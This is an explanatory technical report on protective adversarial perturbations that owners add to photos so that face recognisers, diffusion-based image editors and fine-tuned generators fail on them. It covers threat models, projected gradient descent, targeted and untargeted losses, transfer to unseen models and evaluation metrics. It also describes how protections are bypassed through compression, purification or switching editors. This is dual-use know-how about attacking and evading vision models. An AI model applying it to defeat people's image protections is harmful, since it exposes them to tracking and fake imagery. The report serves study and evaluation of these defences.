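# Protective input perturbations optimised against a frozen model: threat model, size limits and transfer to unseen models

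## What a protective perturbation is and what it acts on

A protective perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an image or recording before releasing it, so that unwanted machine-learning models fail on it while people see or hear much the same thing as before. Usually, the owner of a photograph runs a program that shifts the colour values of its pixels, typically by a few steps out of 255, and posts the altered copy instead of the original. The program uses a model's internals to search for the shifts that disturb the model's output most while staying hard to see.

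Once a portrait is posted online, a face-recognition service may index it and attach a name to it. Somebody may also download it and give it to an image editor with a written instruction. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) shows how a freely available generator turned a picture of two men watching tennis into a wedding photo this way. Or somebody may collect the portrait with a few others of the same person and train a generator further on them, until it can draw that person in scenes that never happened. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a portrait through these uses and notes that the owner controls the file only until it is posted. Any protection must therefore be in the pixels before then.

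### Adversarial examples, with the roles reversed

Protective perturbations rely on the discovery in 2013 that image classifiers give wrong answers on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they get right. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work led by Szegedy. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a photo of a panda, $x$, which a network labels correctly. The network gives a second photo, $\tilde{x}$, a different label, although the two look identical and the distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ is very small. If $f$ is the model and $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$ is the change, then $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$.

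Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes to a picture can have a large effect on a model's output, using a model that multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If every value shifts by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift raises the score. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so if $\epsilon$ and $m$ are both 0.01 (numbers picked only for illustration), the score rises by about 79. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, and would move the score by only around 0.09 if the weights are all of similar size.

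Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like simple sums for the same method to work on them. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, using a rather large shift of a quarter of the pixel range. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, gave to an image, using shifts about as small as the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Other researchers have since proposed other explanations, and the linear one may be incomplete, but it does explain why an optimised pattern affects a network so differently from noise of the same strength.

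Salman and colleagues tested that difference in the protective setting. They compared edits of treated photos with edits of the untreated originals, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and lower values mean more disruption. Random noise gave an average of 0.75 across 60 edits, and their two optimised perturbations gave 0.58 and 0.50. They describe the noise-treated edits as almost identical to the untreated ones, which seems slightly at odds with an average of 0.75. The scores varied considerably between images, but the three treatments ranked in the same order on all six measures they tabulated.

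For most of the time since 2013, researchers have studied adversarial examples as a security threat, in which someone tampers with an input and causes a model that people rely on to fail. Protective perturbations use the same mathematics, but the person tampering is the owner of the picture, who wants the model to fail. Zhang and colleagues present the models' weakness as a durable basis for protection, since a decade of new architectures has not removed it. That claim is reasonable for models in general but much weaker for any single perturbation, which stays unchanged in a posted file while models change.

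In this report, the protector is the party who adds the perturbation, and the operator is the party who runs a model on the released picture against the owner's wish. Papers in the field use other terms, and they use them in opposite senses. Zhang and colleagues also write "protector", but call the other side the "adversary". Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, a dissertation on several widely used protection tools, calls the people protecting their photos the "attackers" and the companies tracking them the "targets". Salman and colleagues call the person editing the photo the adversary, but in the same paper they name their own protective methods the "encoder attack" and the "diffusion attack".

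The term "defence" is also ambiguous. In ordinary security research it means hardening a model against perturbed inputs, for example by training on such inputs or by filtering images before they reach the model. Here the operator uses the same procedures to get past the protection. To interpret a claim that an attack succeeded or a defence held, readers have to check who added the perturbation.

### Changing the picture while the model stays fixed

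A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as $\theta$. To set them, the trainer chooses a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the model's output on input $x$ is from the wanted answer $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope, over many batches of data.

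The loss depends on the picture as well as on the parameters, so it also has a gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. This gradient contains one slope for each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation, which computes the slopes for the parameters during training, also computes these. The protector uses them to change the pixels while the model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change.

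Suppose a model takes two pixels and outputs the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$. A trainer would adjust the weights 3 and $-2$, while a protector keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$. The slopes of the score with respect to the pixels are 3 and $-2$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05. In this model the slopes are the same for every picture. In a deep network they change as the picture changes, so most protection methods take many small steps and recompute the slopes at each one.

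The protector can optimise the perturbation against any quantity computed from the model's output or intermediate activations, provided that quantity has usable gradients with respect to the input. It need not be the loss used to train the model, and a suitable choice depends on how the model is built.

### The parts of a model that a perturbation reaches

A face recogniser turns a photo of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates for that face. *FaceNet* (2015), an influential early design, aims to make the squared distance between the embeddings of two photos small when they show the same person, whatever the lighting or pose, and large when they show different people. Its training compares faces of one person with faces of others and enforces a margin between the two. To recognise a face, the service computes the embedding of a new photo and looks for stored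 embeddings close to it. A protective perturbation is designed to move the photo's embedding away from those of the owner's other photos, or toward somebody else's, while the face looks the same to a human.

Image generators and editors have more parts. Most of the relevant ones are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed to work on pixels directly. *Generative Models* (2026), a text on the field, still describes nearly all large image and video generators as working this way. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the picture $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into pixels. In the Stable Diffusion models, the best-known open family, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three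 colours (196,608 numbers) becomes an array of 32 by 32 by 4 (4,096 numbers).

Between the two sits the denoiser. In training, the system mixes random noise $\epsilon$ (here the noise itself, no longer a size limit) into a latent, more of it at later time steps $t$, and the denoiser learns to predict which noise went in. Its loss is the average over pictures, noise and time steps of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|_2^2,$$

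where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the text prompt $y$ after a text encoder has turned it into a set of vectors. To generate a picture from nothing, the model starts from pure noise and removes a predicted portion of it step after step. To edit an existing picture it starts from that picture's own latent with noise mixed in, so that the result keeps something of the original. The user can also mask off regions that should stay as they are.

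The text prompt enters the model through cross-attention, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a lookup. Each location in the image representation has a query, and the prompt's vectors supply the keys and values. The location receives the most information from the parts of the prompt that best match its query.

The protected picture enters the model through the encoder, and a perturbation can target the encoder alone or the denoising steps as well. Salman and colleagues tried both. Their encoder attack made the encoder represent a photo much as it would represent a plain grey image. Edits of the tennis photo then had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits because the prompt was still steering the denoiser. When they computed the perturbation through several denoising steps as well, the wedding suits disappeared. This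 took far more memory because the gradients have to pass back through every step included.

Denoisers come in two main designs. The older is the U-Net, built mostly from convolutions, which are filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. It shrinks the latent through several resolutions and expands it again, with cross-attention layers along the way. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) proposed replacing the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into square patches and treats each patch as a token, as a language model does with pieces of words. A 32-by-32 latent cut into 2-by-2 patches gives 256 tokens, and attention lets each token use information from all the others. The original version took class labels such as "dog" as input. Later versions take text, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025)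 describes a variant that processes image and text jointly, with separate parameters for each.

The move from U-Nets to transformers matters here because much of the evidence on protection comes from U-Net models. Salman and colleagues, for example, worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a U-Net. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer generator, dates the dominance of U-Nets to about 2023 and names Stable Diffusion 3 among the models that have moved to transformers. A model with a new denoiser can still use an old encoder, though. Rombach and colleagues designed their encoder so that developers could train it once and reuse it with many denoisers, and Peebles and Xie put their transformer behind Stable Diffusion's existing encoder. A perturbation aimed at that encoder would act on the same component in both systems, while one tuned to the U-Net's denoising steps would be applied to a different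 network in the transformer system.

Vision-language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, use an image encoder to convert the picture into vectors that the language model reads together with the user's question. Many of these encoders split their input into patches, as the diffusion transformer does, but they work on pixels and produce vectors for another network rather than a picture. Zhang and colleagues list several protections aimed at these encoders. Some try to stop a model from working out where a photo was taken, which may matter to the owner even when the photo shows no face.

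### Using a model as it is, or training it further

Everything so far concerns an operator submitting a protected photo to a model whose weights do not change. The perturbation is part of the input and may or may not disturb the output. Security researchers call this evasion.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, the operator continues training an already trained model on a small set of pictures, so that its weights shift to fit them. According to Shan, copying an artist's style this way requires as few as 20 works and usually takes under 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card. If those works are perturbed, the perturbations affect the loss gradients with respect to the parameters, and therefore the new weights. The operator can later generate images from a text prompt alone, so any protective effect has to come from the changed weights. In security, tampering with training data is called poisoning.

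The same misuse can take either route. A recognition service may compare embeddings from a fixed network, and then a perturbation protects the photo it was added to. Or, in the setting Shan studies, a tracker may train a recogniser on perturbed photos scraped from the web and then apply it to a clean picture from a street camera. The recogniser has learned to associate that person with the wrong region of the embedding space, so it gives the clean picture another name, and the perturbations protect a photo that does not contain them.

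Systems that generate a person's likeness also differ in whether they change the model's weights. Some add an identity adapter, a component that reads a face from one or more reference photos at generation time without changing any weights, while others fine-tune the model. Zhang and colleagues classify the literature by this distinction, but the papers on five of the methods they list under fixed-weight generation also report tests with fine-tuning.

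"Frozen" describes only the model's state while the protector computes the perturbation. A protector worried about fine-tuning may still use a frozen model for this step, but a perturbation that works against the original weights may not work once fine-tuning changes them. A successful test against a fixed editor is not by itself evidence that it will.

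## The threat model: who knows what, who moves first and what counts as protection

A threat model specifies what each side knows, what it can do and in what order the sides act. Here the protector finishes altering a picture before the operator has it, and possibly before the operator's model exists.

### The full problem

As before, $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ the altered one. With $d$ as some measure of the difference between them, Zhang and colleagues state the protector's task as two conditions:

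$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \neq y.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the protector will accept. The function $g$ represents everything that happens to the file after release, from a platform's compression to a deliberate attempt to remove the perturbation. $F$ is the operator's pipeline, and $y$ is the output the operator wants from it, such as the name of the person in the photo.

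The protector does not know which $F$ and $g$ the operator will use, only that they come from some sets $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. In its strictest form, the second condition must hold with a single $\delta$ for every $F$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$. No perturbation can meet this condition if the sets have no limits, because some $g$ will turn $\tilde{x}$ back into $x$, and the pipeline will then work as if the picture were unprotected. A claim of protection therefore means little until somebody says which models and kinds of processing it covers.

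### The problem that protectors solve instead

Nobody can optimise over models they have never seen, so protectors solve a smaller problem. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, a method for protecting photos against editors that follow written instructions, state it as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(G_\theta(x+\delta, c; \omega),\; G_\theta(x, c; \omega)\big).$$

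$G_\theta$ is the surrogate, a single frozen editor that takes an instruction $c$ and random noise $\omega$. $L$ measures how far the edit of the protected picture is from the edit of the original. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, which Gu and colleagues cap at 8/255. Compared with the full problem, this version uses one model instead of a set, omits $g$, and uses distance from a reference edit in place of the operator's wanted output $y$.

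Some protectors put a little of $g$ back. They choose a few operations $g_1, \dots, g_n$, such as compression and resizing, and maximise the average disruption:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(G_\theta(g_i(x+\delta), c; \omega),\; G_\theta(x, c; \omega)\big).$$

However, an average can look good even when the protection fails completely. If nine operations leave the edit spoiled but a tenth restores it, the operator can use the tenth.

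Solving the smaller problem protects the picture in practice only under assumptions that the formula doesn't show:

- The operator's model responds to $\delta$ much as the surrogate does, and its weights stay fixed.
- The file reaches the model unchanged, or changed only in ways that resemble the sampled operations.
- The operator's instruction has a similar effect to $c$. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, optimised each perturbation for one prompt and then edited the picture with five others. On Stable Diffusion 3, their own method's success rate fell from 79% to 65%, and that of an older method, EditShield, fell from 50% to 26%. Gu and colleagues found a smaller drop for their method, from 90% to 85%, and for one baseline a rise from 58% to 67%, so part of the change may come from the new instructions being harder or easier for the editor.
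- The operator tries once. The same editor gives a different picture with different noise, and an operator can keep the best result. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing a good edit, ten attempts would produce at least one with a probability of 65%. Attempts on one picture are not really independent, so the true figure may be lower, but scoring a single edit for each picture and instruction cannot reveal it.
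- The operator has no unprotected pictures of the same subject. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, assume that an artist has protected every image available online. They call this conservative because it makes copying harder. Somebody with years of older, untreated pictures online is in a worse position.
- A large value of $L$ means that the operator has failed to get what they wanted.

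### What the protector knows about the model

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access that the protector may have to the operator's model. With white-box access, the protector optimises against the model the operator will run. With gray-box access, the protector has a component of that model, such as an image encoder that several editors share. With black-box access, the protector has only surrogates, so the claim of protection depends entirely on the perturbation transferring from them to the operator's model.

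The terms white-box and black-box come from older research on attacks, where the white-box test is the more demanding one. A company that wants to show its classifier is hard to fool should let the attacker see everything, because an attacker's failure with less information proves little. For a protector, the white-box test is the easier one, because it assumes complete knowledge of the target. Passing it shows that a protector with that knowledge can find a suitable perturbation. The owner of a holiday photo can rarely inspect the commercial service that will process it, so the black-box test is closer to the owner's actual position.

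Some researchers also use "black-box" to describe the operator's limited knowledge. In *IPV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for protection against models that turn a photo into a video, the operator is black-box because it knows neither $\delta$ nor the method that produced it. Hönig and colleagues call a removal method black-box when the operator can apply it without access to the internals of the model being fine-tuned. A "black-box" result may therefore mean that the protector had little information, which makes protection harder, or that the operator did, which makes it easier.

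Zhang and colleagues grade 34 protections against fixed-weight generators. Nine have white-box evidence, 17 have gray-box evidence and eight have black-box evidence. The gray-box results are the hardest to interpret because they hold only while the operator uses models related to the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report exactly how the surrogate and the target are related, which would make these results easier to interpret.

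### What the operator does in response

Their scale for the operator's response also has three levels. In a static test, the operator feeds the protected file straight into a fixed pipeline. Routine processing covers compression, resizing and re-encoding by people or platforms that don't know about the protection. An informed countermeasure targets the protection itself, for example by purifying the picture or changing how a model trains on it.

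Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers still test most protections mainly against static or weakly adaptive adversaries. This conclusion covers their whole survey, which includes protections against face recognition and unauthorised training. In their table for fixed-weight generators, they label 18 of the 34 methods adaptive, nine routine and seven static, but the adaptive label means only that somebody tried an informed countermeasure. Targeted Ensemble Defense has the label although its protection degraded under purification. Only five of the 34 methods have both an adaptive label and black-box evidence, and the two labels do not establish that any of the five faced an unknown model and an informed operator in the same experiment. For face-recognition filters, some entries in the corresponding column, such as "reversible", describe a feature of the method rather than a test it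 passed.

The boundary between routine and informed processing is also less clear than the scale suggests. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that an ordinary user may weaken a perturbation without knowing it is there, because an editing service reconstructs the image as part of its normal work. The operator in *IPV-Bench* knows nothing about the particular protection but may still apply preprocessing that takes little effort, in the hope of removing one.

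This scale does not include switching to a different model, which Zhang and colleagues count under access because it tests transfer. That keeps the categories distinct, but an operator whose edit is spoiled would probably try another editor first, and doing so requires no technical skill. A method that has done well against purification but has only white-box results has not been tested against this response.

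### The protector moves first

A protector commits to $\delta$ when releasing the file. The operator chooses $F$ and $g$ later, with access to the file, and can change both after a failure. Ye and Wang (2024) assume the same commitment in the training setting in *Ungeneralizable Examples*, which presents a method for making data useful only to authorised networks. Their protector cannot alter the data after release, cannot interfere with anyone's training and controls only part of the training set.

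A small game shows how much the order matters. Let $D(\delta, F, g)$ be 1 if the operator's pipeline fails and 0 if it works. A protector who moves first can secure the left side of

$$\max_{\delta} \min_{F, g} D(\delta, F, g) \;\le\; \min_{F, g} \max_{\delta} D(\delta, F, g),$$

while the right side is what the protector could secure by moving second. Suppose there are two editors, A and B, and two available perturbations, one that spoils only A's edits and one that spoils only B's. If the operator had to announce an editor in advance, the protector would pick the matching perturbation and always win. Since the protector publishes first, the operator runs the other editor and always gets the edit. The left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

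In a white-box experiment, the researcher fixes the editor and then computes a perturbation for it, as in the order on the right. This can be a fair way to find out whether a model is vulnerable, but it gives the protector the last move, which a real protector doesn't have. Moving first would no longer be a disadvantage if one perturbation within the budget spoiled both A and B, which is why transfer matters so much.

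Artists still move first with pictures already in circulation, even if the protection software later improves. After Hönig and colleagues told the makers of several protection tools how to bypass those tools, the makers of Glaze, a tool for artists, released a new version aimed at those attacks. Artists can use the new version on work they publish from then on, but not on copies that other people have already downloaded.

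The operator also has handicaps. It has neither the original picture nor $\delta$, as Zhao and colleagues note, so it cannot compare its result with the edit it would have got from an unprotected file. This matters less for editing than it might seem, because the operator can judge the output by eye. Limited effort is a more serious handicap, since somebody who tries one free app and gives up never uses the advantage of moving second. Zhang and colleagues want the field to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure, among other things, the burden that a protection places on the operator. Under that standard, a perturbation could be worthwhile even if a determined operator can always remove it.

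### What counts as failure

For a face recogniser, the condition $F(g(\tilde{x})) \neq y$ can be taken literally. Here $y$ is the owner's identity, and the protection succeeds if the service returns no match or the wrong person. The condition doesn't cover other leaks, such as a vision-language model working out where the person is, which may still happen. Zhang and colleagues want tests to measure such leaks.

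An image editor has no single correct output. Many pictures satisfy the instruction "make her a witch", so the condition for protection should be that the output falls outside the set of pictures that would serve the operator. No one can write that set down, so researchers use substitutes for it.

The usual proxy for protection is how much the edit of the protected image differs from the edit of the unprotected original. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) uses five such measures and treats a large difference as a successful defence. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and a lower value means that the two images differ more.

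Dong and colleagues object that an edit can differ greatly from the reference and still follow the instruction. In their witch example, the editor gave the woman in the unprotected photo heavy witch make-up. The edits of two protected versions had features such as a pointed hat instead. Their PSNR scores against the reference were 14.50 and 21.32. Under the distance criterion, these scores suggest very different levels of protection, and the output scoring 14.50 would count as strongly protected. Dong and colleagues count both as failures because both pictures show a witch.

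Dong and colleagues propose that protection succeeds if the output either doesn't match the prompt or is too damaged for the operator to use. To apply this at scale, they ask two multimodal language models to judge each edit and count a success only when both agree. In a check on 150 samples, human judges agreed with the models 74% of the time and with one another 76% of the time. They take this as strong support for the automated score. It suggests that the models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but neither rate is high for a yes-or-no question. Two judges who each answered "success" at random 70% of the time would agree on 58% of samples.

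The two criteria can rank methods very differently. Gu and colleagues report both for Stable Diffusion 3. Edits of images protected by Mist had an average PSNR of 14.09, against 18.96 for the encoder attack by Salman and colleagues. This means roughly three times the squared pixel error for Mist, yet the judged success rates were almost equal, at 56% for Mist and 58% for the encoder attack. AdvDM had nearly the same PSNR as Mist, 13.54, but a success rate of 84%.

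A shared definition doesn't make results comparable between papers either. On the editor InstructPix2Pix, EditShield's success rate is 48% in tests by Dong and colleagues and 77% in tests by Gu and colleagues. The two teams overlap and used almost the same budget, but they used different pictures, judging models and numbers of optimisation steps, any of which might explain the gap.

Another problem is that an edit is supposed to change the picture, so low similarity to the original doesn't by itself show that protection worked. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), a framework for testing protection through successive edits, measures how similar the edited picture remains to the original in identity, style or content, depending on the kind of image. It runs unprotected pictures through the same edits as a control. After one edit with InstructPix2Pix, similarity was 0.469 for pictures protected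 by Mist and 0.729 for unprotected ones. The edit alone therefore accounts for 0.271 of the 0.531 fall from a perfect score of 1, and protection adds 0.260. However, the scoring is inconsistent about whether high or low similarity is better. In the tables for single edits, lower similarity counts as better protection, but a higher "survival ratio" (similarity after editing divided by similarity before it) counts as more robust.

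When the operator fine-tunes a model, protection is judged by whether the model has learned the person or the style. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) defines success as the fine-tuned model failing to reproduce the subject. For artistic style, Hönig and colleagues decided that no automated score was reliable enough, so they asked people to compare images made from protected art with images made from the same artist's unprotected art. Some questions asked which image looked better, and others asked which captured the artist's style, ignoring flaws. Asking separately is useful because a blotchy image could still have a recognisable style, though in their study the two sets of questions gave very similar results. They used online workers as judges because most artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

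How much a protection must degrade the output depends on what the operator wants the picture for. A forger selling prints needs a clean image, but a poor one may be enough for someone spreading a humiliating fake. *IPV-Bench* sets a stricter test than most. It requires the generated video to be degraded both with and without preprocessing, and the protected photo to still look like the original.

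### One portrait, three operators

Suppose the owner of a portrait protects it with DiffusionGuard, which disrupts the early denoising steps. The surrogate is Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting, an editor that redraws a masked region of a picture from a text prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this combination on 2,100 editing tasks with a budget of 16/255, and their averages indicate what three operators might get. PSNR again compares each edit with the same editor's edit of the unprotected original. ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences, scores how well a picture follows its prompt and how good it looks. Higher values on either measure are better for the operator.

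| What the operator does | PSNR | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with the surrogate, version 1.5 | 15.24 | −0.455 |
| Edits with version 2.0 | 15.32 | −0.156 |
| Compresses as JPEG, then edits with 1.5 | 18.35 | 0.026 |
| Compresses as JPEG, then edits with 2.0 | 18.00 | 0.173 |
| For comparison: compresses an unprotected picture, edits with 1.5 | 22.23 | 0.104 |
| For comparison: compresses an unprotected picture, edits with 2.0 | 21.57 | 0.229 |

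If the operator happens to use version 1.5, the model is the surrogate and $g$ does nothing. The protector optimised for this case, and the edits are poor on both scores.

An operator with version 2.0 uses a different but closely related model, so this is gray-box evidence at best on Zhang and colleagues' scale. PSNR barely changes. ImageReward is clearly higher, but only part of the rise is due to version 2.0 scoring better in general. A less closely related editor can make a larger difference. Dong and colleagues' method succeeded in 49% of cases when they computed perturbations on InstructPix2Pix and then edited the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 79% when they computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 3 itself.

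The operator who compresses the file first doesn't need to know that it is protected. Compression closes a little under half of the PSNR gap to the unprotected picture with either editor, so someone using a distance criterion could report that much of the protection survives. But it closes about 85% of the ImageReward gap, and the operator gets an edit that follows the prompt almost as well as it would have without protection. DiffusionGuard is unusually sensitive to compression. For AdvDM, compression raised PSNR on version 1.5 only from 15.70 to 16.27.

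## How the perturbation is computed on a frozen model

For a deep network, no formula gives the best $\delta$, so protectors search for a good one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack that relies on gradients alone. Most protection methods use much the same search procedure and differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that the search raises or lowers. The loss determines which parts of the model the protector needs and how long each picture takes to protect.

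### Projected gradient descent step by step

Let $x$ be the original picture, with colour values between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the loss that the protector wants to raise, $\epsilon$ the budget and $\alpha$ the step size. PGD then works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$, or with random values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Run the frozen model on $x + \delta$ and backpropagate the loss to the input. This gives the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$, which has one slope for each colour value.
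3. Add $\alpha$ to every entry of $\delta$ with a positive slope, and subtract $\alpha$ from every entry with a negative slope.
4. Project onto the budget by replacing any entry above $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ and any entry below $-\epsilon$ with $-\epsilon$.
5. Clip $x + \delta$ to the range from 0 to 1, so that it remains a valid picture, and adjust $\delta$ to match.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then save $x + \delta$.

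In one line, with $\Pi$ standing for steps 4 and 5, the update is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\delta^{(k)})\big)\big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this update to attack classifiers and then trained them to resist it. A protector who wants to lower a loss subtracts the step instead of adding it.

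Gu and colleagues start from zero and take 20 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. Salman and colleagues take 200 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. In both cases the steps add up to far more than the budget, so a colour value can cross its whole allowed range and turn back if its slope changes sign. Starting from zero with steps of 1/255 also keeps the result on values that an 8-bit file can store, whereas after a random start, saving the file rounds the perturbation slightly.

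Salman and colleagues' formula is a better guide to reimplementing their encoder attack than the pseudocode in their appendix. As printed, the pseudocode subtracts the whole perturbation from the already altered picture at every step, so the total change could exceed the size limit.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose a frozen encoder turns two pixels into the number $E(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, and the protector wants to raise that number. The original picture is $x = (0.50, 0.20)$, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. The slopes of $E$ are 2 and $-1$, so each step raises the first pixel and lowers the second.

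| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After the first step | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| After the second step, before projection | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| After projection | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.89 |

A third step would overshoot again, and the projection would return the pixels to the same values, so 0.89 is the highest value within the budget. Clipping has no effect here, but if the second pixel had started at 0.01, it could have fallen only to 0, and $E$ would have risen by 0.07 instead of 0.09.

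The same reasoning gives the largest possible gain for any linear score $w \cdot x$. A perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. No term of this sum can exceed $|w_i|\epsilon$, so

$$w \cdot \delta \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

and the two sides are equal when $\delta_i = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$. In the example, this gives $0.03 \times 3 = 0.09$.

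In a linear model with weights $w$, the optimised perturbation changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This equals the $\epsilon m n$ given by Goodfellow and colleagues for $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. Random signs would typically change the score by only about $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are equal in size, the optimised change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, so its advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels.

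The sign rule follows from how the protector measures the perturbation's size. *Prior Convictions* (2018), a paper on attacks without access to gradients, notes that when the limit applies to $\|\delta\|_2$, the step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. The colour values with the steepest slopes then change most. When the limit applies to each colour value separately, changing one value doesn't reduce how far another can change, so a value with a tiny slope changes as much as one with a steep slope. This helps explain why these perturbations spread over the whole picture, including plain areas where people are more likely to notice them.

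### What the search finds in a deep network

A single sign step of size $\epsilon$ is optimal only if the model is linear. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) describes the one-step method as maximising a linear approximation of the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, but it could still stop at a local maximum well below the global maximum.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures, using classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, without outliers. In separate runs, the loss levelled off after a few steps. However, the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set.

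This suggests that one run usually gets a protector close to the highest loss that PGD can reach. It also suggests that a surrogate has many very different perturbations with almost the same loss, so the protector cannot tell from the loss alone which of them would work on another model. These findings may apply less well to image editors, since an editor's loss often depends on random noise as well as on the picture.

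### Targeted and untargeted losses

*Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) defines a targeted attack on a classifier as one that makes it give a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any label except the original one. The same choice exists for an encoder $\mathcal{E}$. An untargeted protector maximises the distance from the original representation, and a targeted one minimises the distance to a chosen representation $z_T$:

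$$\max_{\delta} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\delta} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_T\|_2^2.$$

*DCT-Shield* (2025), a paper on perturbations that survive compression, cites EditShield as an example of the untargeted form and the encoder attack by Salman and colleagues as an example of the targeted form.

In the two-pixel case, the untargeted loss $(E - 0.80)^2$ is equally high at $E = 0.89$ and $E = 0.71$, so the protector can move in either direction. But the loss is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$, where its slope is zero, so PGD never leaves that point. An untargeted loss of this form therefore needs a random start. With a target of 0.20, the loss $(E - 0.20)^2$ has a nonzero slope at $\delta = 0$, and PGD lowers $E$ to 0.71, the closest it can get to the target within the budget. A targeted perturbation that doesn't reach its target can still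 be useful if it moves the representation far enough to spoil the operator's output.

The untargeted search can follow whichever direction gives the largest change. A target is more useful when several pictures should all move in the same direction, such as when an operator trains a recogniser on them.

### Moving a face embedding

Fawkes is a tool against the tracker in Shan's setting, who scrapes photos and trains a recogniser on them. It uses a targeted loss:

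$$\min_{\delta} \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|_2^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is a face-embedding network and $x_T$ is a photo of somebody else. The protector chooses a single other person for all the owner's photos, so that the recogniser learns to associate the owner with one wrong region. If every photo moved in its own direction, the recogniser might simply learn that this person's photos vary a lot.

LowKey uses an untargeted loss. It pushes the embedding away from the original under several recognisers $f_1, \dots, f_m$ at once:

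$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)\|_2^2}{\|f_i(x)\|_2^2}.$$

Dividing by the length of the original embedding stops a recogniser whose embeddings have large values from dominating the sum. The full loss also includes the same distance for a slightly blurred copy of the protected photo. Both tools limit visible change with a perceptual measure rather than a cap on each colour value.

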